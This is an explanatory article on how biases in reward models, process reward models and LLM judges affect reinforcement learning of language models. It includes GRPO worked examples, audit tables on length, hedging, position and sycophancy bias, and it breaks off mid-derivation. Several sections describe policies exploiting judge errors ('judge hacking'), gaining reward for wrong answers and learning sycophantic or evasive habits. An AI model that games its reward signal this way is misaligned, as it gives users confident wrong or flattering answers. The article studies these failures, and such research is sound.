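# Biases in learned judges used as rewards in reinforcement learning, and their effect on how the trained policy generalises

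## How reward models, process reward models and LLM judges steer training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it with a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with a high reward more likely. Developers apply this method to large language models after pretraining to make them follow instructions, solve mathematical problems or admit that they do not know something. The grader can be an answer key, a program that runs tests or a person, but often it is another neural network, called a learned judge. Judges make mistakes, many of which follow a pattern, and the algorithm reinforces highly rewarded outputs even when the judge was wrong. Researchers who study judge bias try to establish which of these mistakes affect the trained model's behaviour, and whether the effects are limited to the training questions or also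 appear on other tasks.

The model being trained is called the *policy*, written π. For a question x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists several ways the method differs from classical reinforcement learning. Training starts from a capable pretrained model instead of random parameters. A whole answer, however long, counts as one action and usually earns one reward, and the answer does not affect which question comes next.

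### One update, worked through

Several of the most recent experiments on judges use the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in their runs. The grader scores each one. The algorithm then gives answer i an *advantage*, which is its reward rᵢ minus the group's mean reward r̄, divided by the group's standard deviation s:

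$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

An answer's advantage is positive if it scores above its group's mean and negative if it scores below. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer receives the same advantage, as *OR Else* (2026), a preprint on policy-update rules, explains. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability very far at once.

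In a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The correct total is 41. If the policy writes four answers, 41, 28, 33 and 31, and the grader wrongly accepts 31, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, and GRPO reinforces the wrong answer of 31 as much as the correct answer of 41.

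If the grader had scored the group correctly, as 1, 0, 0, 0, the right answer would have had an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The single mistaken verdict therefore turns a push against 31 into a push towards it, and weakens the push towards 41 by over two fifths.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, reproduces a solution in which a policy with 1.5 billion parameters gets every intermediate number right but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to make 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters still gives it a reward of 0.82 out of 1. Since all tokens in the solution share one advantage, a positive advantage would make the faulty sum more likely along with the correct steps.

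In GRPO, only differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question matter. If a judge gives every answer in the group the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a preprint on LLM judges as GRPO rewards in medicine and science, uses the share of such uniform groups as one measure of how useful a judge is for training. A judge that is accurate on average can still provide little training signal if its scores rarely distinguish between the answers the policy generates.

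### Three ways to make a judge

A *reward model* gives a whole answer one score. Developers usually build it from human comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

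$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other is chosen about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P over the pairs people have labelled. Lambert describes the network as a language model with a small linear layer on top that converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained the reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

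Because the formula contains only a difference between scores, the data cannot determine their absolute level. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, a preprint on attempts to debias reward models, that adding the same amount to all the scores for a given prompt does not change the fit. This is harmless under GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. A more serious problem is that the comparisons also do not determine which property of the preferred answer earned the preference. A feature that merely accompanies good answers can fit the data as well as one that makes them good.

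For tasks with clearly right and wrong answers, developers can train a judge on answers labelled for correctness to predict the probability that an answer is right. Researchers call this judge an outcome reward model, though Lambert warns that they use the term in several ways.

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Its training data are worked solutions in which every step carries a label, commonly −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral and 1 for correct. In the simpler version with two labels, yᵢ = 1 for a valid step i and 0 for an invalid one, and the network predicts a probability pᵢ that the step is valid, given the question and all the steps before it. Training minimises

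$$-\sum_{i} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

Labelling the steps is the expensive part of training a process reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes labels produced by human experts and by automatic procedures. A label can indicate either whether a step is correct in itself or how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. Developers can estimate that likelihood without human readers by sampling many continuations from the step and counting how many end correctly. The two kinds of label can easily differ, since a policy may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. Developers also divide the text into steps differently. Some treat each line as a step, while others merge neighbouring lines or split the text where the model's confidence drops.

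During training, the PRM's step scores replace the single reward at the end. Shao and colleagues standardise these scores across the group, then give each token the sum of the standardised scores from its own step onwards. This is one of several ways to combine them.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades through an ordinary prompt, often with no special training at all. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, a preprint on trivia questions, give the judge the question and the proposed answer and instruct it to reply with one word, Yes or No. They ignore the word itself and read off the probabilities behind it:

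$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{p(\text{“Yes”})}{p(\text{“Yes”}) + p(\text{“No”})}$$

at the first token of the reply. To get a verdict from this number one needs a *cut*, a threshold above which the answer counts as accepted. With the cut at 0.5, one of their judges, the open model Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70 to 80 per cent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. Yue and Vance therefore also raised the cut until the judge accepted only 35 per cent. On that setting an answer needs a score above 0.98. "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic scored 0.96, and so the judge rejected it.

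Other experimenters use a continuous reward instead of a cutoff. Wang subtracts the judge's raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes" and rescales the difference to a reward between 0 and 1, so the reward rises with the judge's confidence in "Yes". An LLM judge can also write a critique before its verdict. Liu and colleagues find that such generative judges usually beat score-only models built on the same language model at picking the best of several answers, but that the critiques make grading slower. Speed matters because training calls the judge so often. A run in Yue and Vance has 120 steps, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question, and so needs up to 30,720 verdicts.

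A judge with the correct answer in its prompt has to compare two texts. A *reference-free* judge has only the question and the candidate answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) point out in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* that, for factual questions, such a judge must rely on the knowledge in its parameters or on tools such as web search. Where that knowledge is lacking, it may make up reasons for its verdict. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge looking at a finished answer measures how plausible it is, and that training can find answers that are plausible but wrong. Both works are preprints.

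### Why developers use judges

A simple program can grade answers when an answer key exists. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond such programs. First, many tasks have no key, or one is too expensive to obtain. A reply to a patient's question, for example, can be good in many ways, and string matching will not recognise them all. Second, a verdict on the final answer is a sparse signal. A thirty-step solution that fails at step twenty-nine receives the same zero reward as one that fails at the start, so the policy gets no information about where the error occurred. A PRM is intended to provide that information.

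Step scores do not always help. Shao and colleagues got better results from them than from answer scores on two mathematics benchmarks, but Liu and colleagues, who reviewed later work, consider the advantage of process reward models (PRMs) less clear in reinforcement learning than in picking the best of several finished solutions.

A judge can be the whole reward or a part of it. As an *auxiliary* signal it adds to an outcome check,

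$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{outcome}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{judge}}(x,y),$$

where λ sets its weight. If λ is small enough, a wrong answer with handsome steps still earns less than a right answer with ugly ones. When the judge stands in for the outcome, nothing in the reward contradicts it. Many training recipes contain both situations. In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that Lambert uses as an example, the developers graded reasoning problems with automatic checks and general requests with reward models trained on preferences. The same policy thus learned from a key on some prompts and from a judge alone on others.

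### The objective and its KL penalty

Maximising a judge's score without any restraint can carry a policy far from the text it started out writing. Most recipes therefore subtract a charge for moving away. Writing r̃ for the judge's reward and π_ref for the model before training, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\tilde r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

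The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence D_KL is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the policy matches the starting model π_ref, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model would rarely have written. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase reward. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with r̃/β. Lamparth and colleagues stress that β matters in this objective only relative to the scale of the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

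GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss rather than to the rewards, so the advantages still depend only on how the answers' rewards compare. Shao and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, Yue and Vance used 0.2, and Wang used no penalty. These differences matter when comparing results. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty, between 22 and 94 per cent of the policies' answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge.

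### Proxy reward, true reward and the two kinds of error

The *proxy reward* r̃ is the score the judge gives. The *true reward* r is the score that a correct measure of the intended goal would give. Training raises the average of r̃ under the policy, but developers want a high average of r. A *bias* is a systematic gap between the two, as opposed to random error, that correlates with some recognisable feature of the question or the answer.

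When verdicts are binary, the gap takes two forms. A *false accept* is a wrong answer that the judge rewards, like the 31 pictures. A *false reject* is a right answer that it doesn't reward, like Rome at 0.96. Raising the threshold for acceptance reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. A better judge makes fewer false accepts at the same rate of false rejects. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of right answers before training began. At these thresholds, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers, and a judge with 1.5 billion from the same family accepted 45 per cent.

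False rejects can train a policy to say "I don't know" instead of giving correct answers. Yue and Vance give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected reward only if the judge accepts more than half the time. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, the policy answers correctly seven times and says "I don't know" once, and the judge rejects all seven answers. The GRPO formula gives "I don't know" an advantage of about +2.65 and each correct answer about −0.38. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to say "I don't know", even though the judge didn't score that response.

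True reward is an estimate, because answer keys miss valid answers. On NQ-open, a set of real search questions with short reference answers, Yue and Vance found that string matching rejected 37 to 39 per cent of the answers that a closer audit counted as right. They therefore call an answer right if either the key or an audit by a much stronger model accepts it. Human annotators agreed with that audit on 93 per cent of the items they could settle.

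### Which answers, and which questions

A judge has no single error rate. The rate depends on the questions and answers one tests it on, and Lamparth and colleagues give the relevant collections formal names. The *audit distribution* is a fixed set of questions and answers, such as a public benchmark for reward models, on which someone checks the judge. The *policy-induced distribution* consists of what the judge must actually score during training. If D(x) is the probability of drawing question x, it is

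$$\mu_\pi(x,y) = D(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$$

The policy π in this formula changes with every update, so the distribution changes too, while the audit set stays the same. In 2024, Shao and colleagues thought an old reward model might no longer suffice for the current policy, so they tried retraining it on the policy's new answers, mixed with 10 per cent older data.

*Held-out questions* are questions that the experimenter keeps out of training and later uses to test the policy. Yue and Vance train on 750 questions from each dataset and test on about 750 others. Held-out questions vary in how much they differ from the training questions. From PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, Yue and Vance took the ones about the most popular entities. Of the 750 held-out PopQA questions, 324 closely resembled a training question or shared an answer with one. They therefore report the results that this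 overlap could affect both with and without those 324 questions.

A judge "generalising" can mean that it still scores correctly once training has changed the answers it scores, or that the policy carries the behaviour the judge rewarded over to questions it never trained on. The judge's scoring can deteriorate without affecting the policy's behaviour on other questions. For example, the judge may reward a peculiar wrong answer that appears only late in training, while the policy merely memorises that answer for one question. The policy can also learn a harmful behaviour that carries over to other questions when the judge has not deteriorated at all. If the judge rejects right answers on some topic at a constant rate throughout training, the policy may learn to avoid that topic everywhere.

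The judge and the policy can also become less accurate together. In Wang's runs with a judge of 3 billion parameters, the judge accepted 57 per cent of the smaller policy's answers to 200 held-out problems at the start and 91 per cent after 150 steps, while the share of those problems that the policy solved fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The judge scored the new answers less accurately than the old ones, and the policy had never received a reward on these problems.

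## What a judge's bias is, and where it comes from

Two judges with the same error rate can differ greatly in which answers they reward. If an erratic judge misgrades a random tenth of all answers, a right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so right answers still earn much more. A biased judge might instead accept every wrong answer that ends with a confident summary and grade everything else correctly. If those wrong answers make up a tenth of the total, its error rate is also one in ten, but a wrong answer with a confident summary earns 1, the same as a right answer. Averaging over many samples evens out the random mistakes but doesn't remove the reward for confident summaries.

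One can measure the bias towards a feature z by comparing answers that have the same true reward r, some with the feature and some without it:

$$b_z = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r,\ z \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r,\ z \text{ absent}]$$

This difference is zero for the erratic judge, whatever the feature. For the biased judge, it is 1 among wrong answers when z is the confident summary.

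A difference of this kind does not prove that the judge responds to z itself, because answers with confident summaries may have something else in common. Experimenters therefore try to change the feature and leave the rest of the answer alone. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, a preprint that introduces a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, build their definition on this idea. In their notation a verdict can depend on the quality Q of each answer at the task, on irrelevant attributes Z such as tone or formatting, and on the context C in which the judge reads the answers. A judge is biased if changes in Z or C shift its verdicts systematically while Q stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a preprint on judges of text summaries, express the same requirement as a probability. For fixed texts X, a cue C should leave the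 distribution of verdicts v unchanged:

$$\Pr(v \mid X, C) = \Pr(v \mid X)$$

They test this by showing the judge a label that identifies which summary a language model wrote, then hiding the label, inverting it, or replacing it with an uninformative badge.

A feature is *relevant* if changing it changes the true reward, and *spurious* otherwise. In a mathematics answer, the final number is relevant and a bold heading is spurious. A spurious feature can still correlate with quality. If careful writers both use headings and get their sums right, headings predict correct answers in the data, even though adding a heading to a wrong answer does not correct it.

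Zhou and colleagues do not count mistakes that come from ignorance or poor reasoning as bias, and call them judgment errors instead. A judge that prefers an answer giving 7 as the square root of 36 makes a judgment error, because it would prefer that answer whatever the tone or layout. The distinction helps to diagnose a judge, but it is less useful for predicting the effects of training. A judge that knows little chemistry may reject correct answers to chemistry questions throughout a training run. This error is tied to a recognisable feature, the topic, as closely as a preference for headings is tied to formatting. It is therefore also a bias in the broader sense of a systematic gap between proxy reward and true reward.

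### Length, confidence and agreement

Longer answers are often better because they contain an explanation or a warning that shorter ones leave out, so a judge that gives them higher scores on average is not necessarily biased. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. By their standard, a judge may take length into account as long as it chooses a right answer over a wrong one equally often whether the right answer is short or long.

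Their results show that a plain correlation can mislead. On RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models, the four newer models in the audit gave higher rewards to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. But when the researchers lengthened only the right answer to mathematics problems, the same four models chose it less often than before. This controlled comparison shows that the models penalise length, at least in mathematics, despite the positive correlation.

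Confidence is harder, since confident answers are often right and a reader is better served by a plain right answer than by a hesitant one. When the answer is wrong, hesitation is useful because it warns the reader. Fein and colleagues write C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and +U for an added expression of uncertainty, and require the ranking

$$\tilde r(C) \ge \tilde r(C{+}U) \ge \tilde r(I{+}U) \ge \tilde r(I)$$

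A judge with a bias against uncertainty may score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, or even above a hedged right one. Ranking these answers correctly is a fair standard only for a judge that can do the task, because a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones has no basis for the ranking.

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. Even then, a judge that cannot determine the answer may reasonably use the user's opinion as evidence. Fein and colleagues therefore count only questions on which the reward model scores the right option highest when the user offers no opinion. On these questions, the user's suggestion should never change the model's choice, whether the suggestion is right or wrong.

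All these tests rely on questions with checkable answers. Nobody can double the length of a business plan while keeping its quality fixed in the same way, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

### What audits of judges have found

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the research institute AllenAI, and the oldest, a 2023 model built on the DeBERTa language model. The table gives the main results in per cent, except in the hedging column, which gives a loss in percentage points.

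| Reward model | Chooses a concise right answer over a wrong one | Chooses a verbose right answer over a wrong one | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
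| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |

JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, covers more judges and biases. It tests seven reward models and eleven LLM judges, all from 2025 or earlier, on 12 biases. The researchers started from pairs of answers that people had ranked. For style biases, a language model rewrote both answers, removing the stylistic feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then checked the pairs, and the researchers discarded any in which the rewriting seemed to have reversed which answer was better. Their main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of pairs a judge ranked correctly before the change that it ranks wrongly afterwards.

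Singhal and colleagues drew attention to length bias in reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023. To test for it in reward models, Fein and colleagues had a language model attempt grade-school problems 100 times each, and picked one right and one wrong solution, averaging about 171 and 184 words. The language model then expanded the right solution to about 477 words. DeBERTa chose the short version of the right solution no more often than chance, and the long version 84 per cent of the time. The increase reflects a preference for longer text rather than skill at mathematics. The newer models chose the right solution less often when it was longer, by between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the old preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

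The AllenAI model made opposite errors in the two studies. It penalised long answers on Fein and colleagues' mathematics problems, but on the general requests in JudgeBiasBench it switched to the longer, worse answer in 38 per cent of the pairs it had initially ranked correctly. Some of those switches may be defensible, because shortening the better answer can remove useful content. Still, a judge's length bias measured on one task would be a poor guide to what it rewards on another.

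**Expressed uncertainty.** Beginning a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leading model on RewardBench 2 at the time of the audit, scored a hesitant right answer above a plain wrong one in only 26.5 per cent of cases. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hesitant one higher in 0.7 per cent of cases. One exception to the preference for plain answers was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong options, where it scored hesitant wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63 per cent of the time.

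Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which label earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model would give the highest reward to the high-confidence label on questions it can answer and to the low-confidence label on the others. The rank correlation between the highest-reward label and the model's correctness was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for DeBERTa.

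**Position.** A reward model's scores can depend on the order of the options inside a question, although it scores one answer at a time and so cannot favour whichever answer comes first. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D. On multiple-choice mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, it was only 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B.

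LLM judges often compare two answers side by side, so the order of the answers also affects their verdicts. When Zhou and colleagues moved the better answer from first place to second, GPT-3.5-Turbo reversed 53 per cent of its correct rankings and Qwen3-8B 46 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before giving a verdict, reversed 8 per cent.

**Sycophancy.** Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on human preferences often favour an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. All five reward models in the newer audit still do this on questions they can answer unaided. The AllenAI model almost always favoured the right answer when the user suggested it, but it also favoured the user's wrong answer in 58 per cent of cases. DeBERTa favoured the user's wrong answer in 63 per cent of cases, but that figure probably mixes sycophancy with random error. It also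 failed to favour the right answer in about 40 per cent of cases where the user suggested it, which suggests that it often guesses and that some questions counted as ones it could answer only because it guessed correctly.

In JudgeBiasBench, adding a citation or a reference to an authority to the worse answer flipped 28 per cent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct rankings, but only 3 per cent of those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 4 per cent of those of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models. Attractive formatting had a larger effect, flipping 12 to 62 per cent of correct rankings across the 18 judges. A statement that most people preferred the worse answer flipped 20 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct rankings.

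Zhou and colleagues also put statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better answer. In the test of race, one reward model reversed 55 per cent of its correct rankings. They interpret this as discriminatory association, but the judge may instead mark down an answer because it opens with an irrelevant personal statement. The design cannot fully separate the two explanations.

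**Style and the judge's own model family.** Among the earlier results that Tapwal and colleagues review is a finding by Zheng and colleagues that LLM judges favour answers from their own family of models. Fein and colleagues looked for a related effect in reward models. They used ten language models to measure how typical an answer is of each one's writing. If s_m(y | x) is the log-probability per byte that model m assigns to answer y, the measure is

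$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x)$$

Subtracting the median removes what makes a text likely under all the models, such as common phrasing. Over 4,800 answers, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward had an average size of about 0.1, though for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The effect is weak, and the evidence for bias is less direct than in the other tests because this test didn't hold quality constant. If one language model tends to write better answers, a good judge would also reward text that resembles its style.

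Separately, Fein and colleagues deleted directions in the reward models' internal states that encode particular features. This reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases but did not solve sycophancy, which shares its internal representation with useful signals.

A flip rate can overstate all these biases, since a judge that is close to undecided may change its ranking after any rewording. One check is to count flips from wrong to right as well. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of more than a fifth of the 4,504 pairs. For the larger Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model the counts were 288 and 243, a net loss of 1.5 per cent, just short of conventional statistical significance. Its overall flip rate of 11 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how far the added features pulled it in one direction. The totals combine different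 biases, however, so an improvement elsewhere can hide a large effect of formatting.

### What preference data leave undetermined

Some bias would arise even if annotators never tired and always agreed, because comparisons cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together. Suppose a reward model computes its score as w₁ × correct + w₂ × long, where each feature is 0 or 1, and in every training pair the preferred answer is both correct and long while the rejected one is neither. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between the two scores, which is w₁ + w₂ in every pair. The weights (2, 0), which reward only correctness, therefore fit the data exactly as well as (1, 1), which reward both features equally, or (0, 2), which reward only length.

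Suppose the reward model then compares a short right answer with a long wrong one. The gap in favour of the right answer is w₁ − w₂, which is 2, 0 or −2 depending on the weights, so the predicted probability that people prefer the right answer is 88, 50 or 12 per cent. Although the three reward models have identical scores on the training data, one favours the right answer, one favours neither and one favours the wrong answer.

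Training still arrives at some particular set of weights. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyse a simplified case in which only the final linear layer of a reward model learns. They show that its weights come to point in the direction of the smallest vector u that separates every training pair by a fixed margin:

$$\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle u,\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}\rangle \ge 1 \ \text{ for every pair}$$

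Here h is the language model's internal state after reading the question and the answer, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. In the example with two features, this rule gives correctness and length equal weight, so the reward model scores the short right answer and the long wrong one equally. If the internal state changes three times as much with length as with correctness, length also gets three times the weight, so it contributes nine times as much to the score. The long wrong answer then scores much higher. A feature that pretraining has made prominent can thus get most of the weight even though it did not cause the preference. Pairs in which people chose a short right answer over a long wrong one would correct this, if the data contains them.

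### What annotators like

The comparisons also reflect the habits and circumstances of the people who make them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that affect preference labels. A single score cannot represent disagreement. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer a blunt reply and 40 per cent a gentle one, the Bradley-Terry model scores the blunt reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the policy receives that extra reward for bluntness whoever it is talking to.

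Whether an annotator's taste becomes a bias depends on what the developers want. A reward model that favours polished prose may have learned the right preference if they want answers that the average annotator likes. If they want correct answers, that preference is an error the model has learned from the annotators, and more data from the same annotators would strengthen it.

Human taste does not explain every bias, though. According to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, Lee and colleagues found that LLM judges penalise expressions of uncertainty while human judges do not.

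### Memorised features of the dataset

A reward model can also learn facts about how its dataset came about. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, a preprint, trained the same reward model, with one billion parameters, on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 of the subsets and was absent from five. The memorisation score of a pair compares how well the reward model ranks it in the two situations:

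$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

A high score means the reward model gets the pair right only after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues then tested which properties of the answers, conversations and annotators predict the score. They used two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs).

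In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the identity of the writer was one of the strongest predictors. The reward model's input doesn't include this identity, but the style of an answer can reveal it. Accuracy fell substantially on new pairs where the annotator had preferred an answer from a language model that people usually disliked. It fell only moderately on such pairs in the training data, because the reward model had memorised many of these exceptions.

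All the answers to a given prompt in Community come from the same language model, so the reward model could not use the writer's identity there, but a different artefact appeared. The reward model did much worse on new pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education than on the pairs it had trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these annotators and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. However, almost all the annotators with less education had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had organised to include more such people.

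The reward models also generalised easily to new pairs in which people preferred the longer answer or the one that did what the user asked, but they had to memorise cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In some of the most strongly memorised pairs in PRISM, the preferred answer was a single word. During reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers, so the memorised exceptions are of little help, and the reward follows the crude rule that longer and more compliant answers are better.

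The reward models also memorised pairs that hardly required it. How strongly people preferred one answer predicted the models' performance very well on the training pairs but poorly on new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones.

These findings are associations between features and scores, and they do not establish what happens inside the reward model. The estimates are noisy because each pair was absent from only five training runs. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

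### How the judge computes its score

Two reward models can start from the same language model, learn from the same comparisons with the same loss and still acquire different biases. An *explicit* reward model computes its score with an added linear layer, as described above. An *implicit* reward model uses the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

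One kind of judge gives an answer a high score if preference training has made that answer more likely than it was under the starting model. This scoring rule comes from direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Razin and colleagues explain the difference by following one training step. The step uses a pair (y⁺, y⁻), and they calculate how it changes the score of a new answer ȳ to a question x̄. With the internal states fixed, the change for an explicit reward model is

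$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\ h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and g is a positive number that grows with the model's error on the pair. The score rises if the internal state for the new answer resembles the one for y⁺ more than the one for y⁻. Since internal states tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred answer gains as well. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on whether the individual tokens match. Making one word more likely makes its alternatives less likely, so an answer that expresses the same idea in different words can lose reward.

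To test the prediction, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models were still 100 per cent accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2 per cent accurate. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the implicit models consistently preferred the wrong reply once the wording changed.

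The contrast was smaller with realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, the explicit models ranked 75 per cent of new pairs correctly and the implicit models 65 per cent. With paraphrased or translated answers, the figures were 67 and 60 per cent. On mathematics and code, however, the implicit models did better, by 72 to 62 per cent. Their weakness is therefore specific to changes of wording. Razin and colleagues leave open why the implicit models sometimes do better when the subject changes.

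### Questions the judge cannot answer

Badshah and colleagues point out that a judge without the correct answer to a factual question must rely on its own knowledge or on tools, so gaps in that knowledge may be another source of systematic error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a preprint, language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and reached an average substantive accuracy below 40 per cent. When another language model graded the papers, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. This fits the idea that a judge grades poorly where it would answer poorly, but it doesn't establish ignorance as the cause, because a judge could answer the questions correctly and still apply different standards from a human examiner.

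A judge can sometimes recognise a right answer without being able to produce one. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Their implicit reward models separated valid from invalid routes in 99.3 per cent of new cases, although the same models generated no valid routes. A judge's ignorance should therefore do the most damage where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it, as with a person's date of birth.

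When a judge cannot assess correctness, superficial features may also influence its score more. In Fein and colleagues' audit, length had the largest effect on DeBERTa, the one reward model that could not tell correct solutions of ordinary length from incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues found lower flip rates in large general-purpose models and in models that reason before giving a verdict, and attribute this partly to broader knowledge. Neither comparison varied knowledge alone, since the judges also differed in age, size and training data.

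## How training pressure turns a judge's error into behaviour

A judge's bias affects training only if the policy sometimes writes answers that benefit from it. Such answers may be rare before training, so a judge that errs only on them can seem good enough. Training then changes how often they appear, and with a KL penalty, one can calculate how often they will appear in the end.

### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

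For each question x, the policy that best trades average reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\tilde r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a preprint on simulating reinforcement learning for agents, includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r̃ and substituting the result into the objective gives, for a single question,

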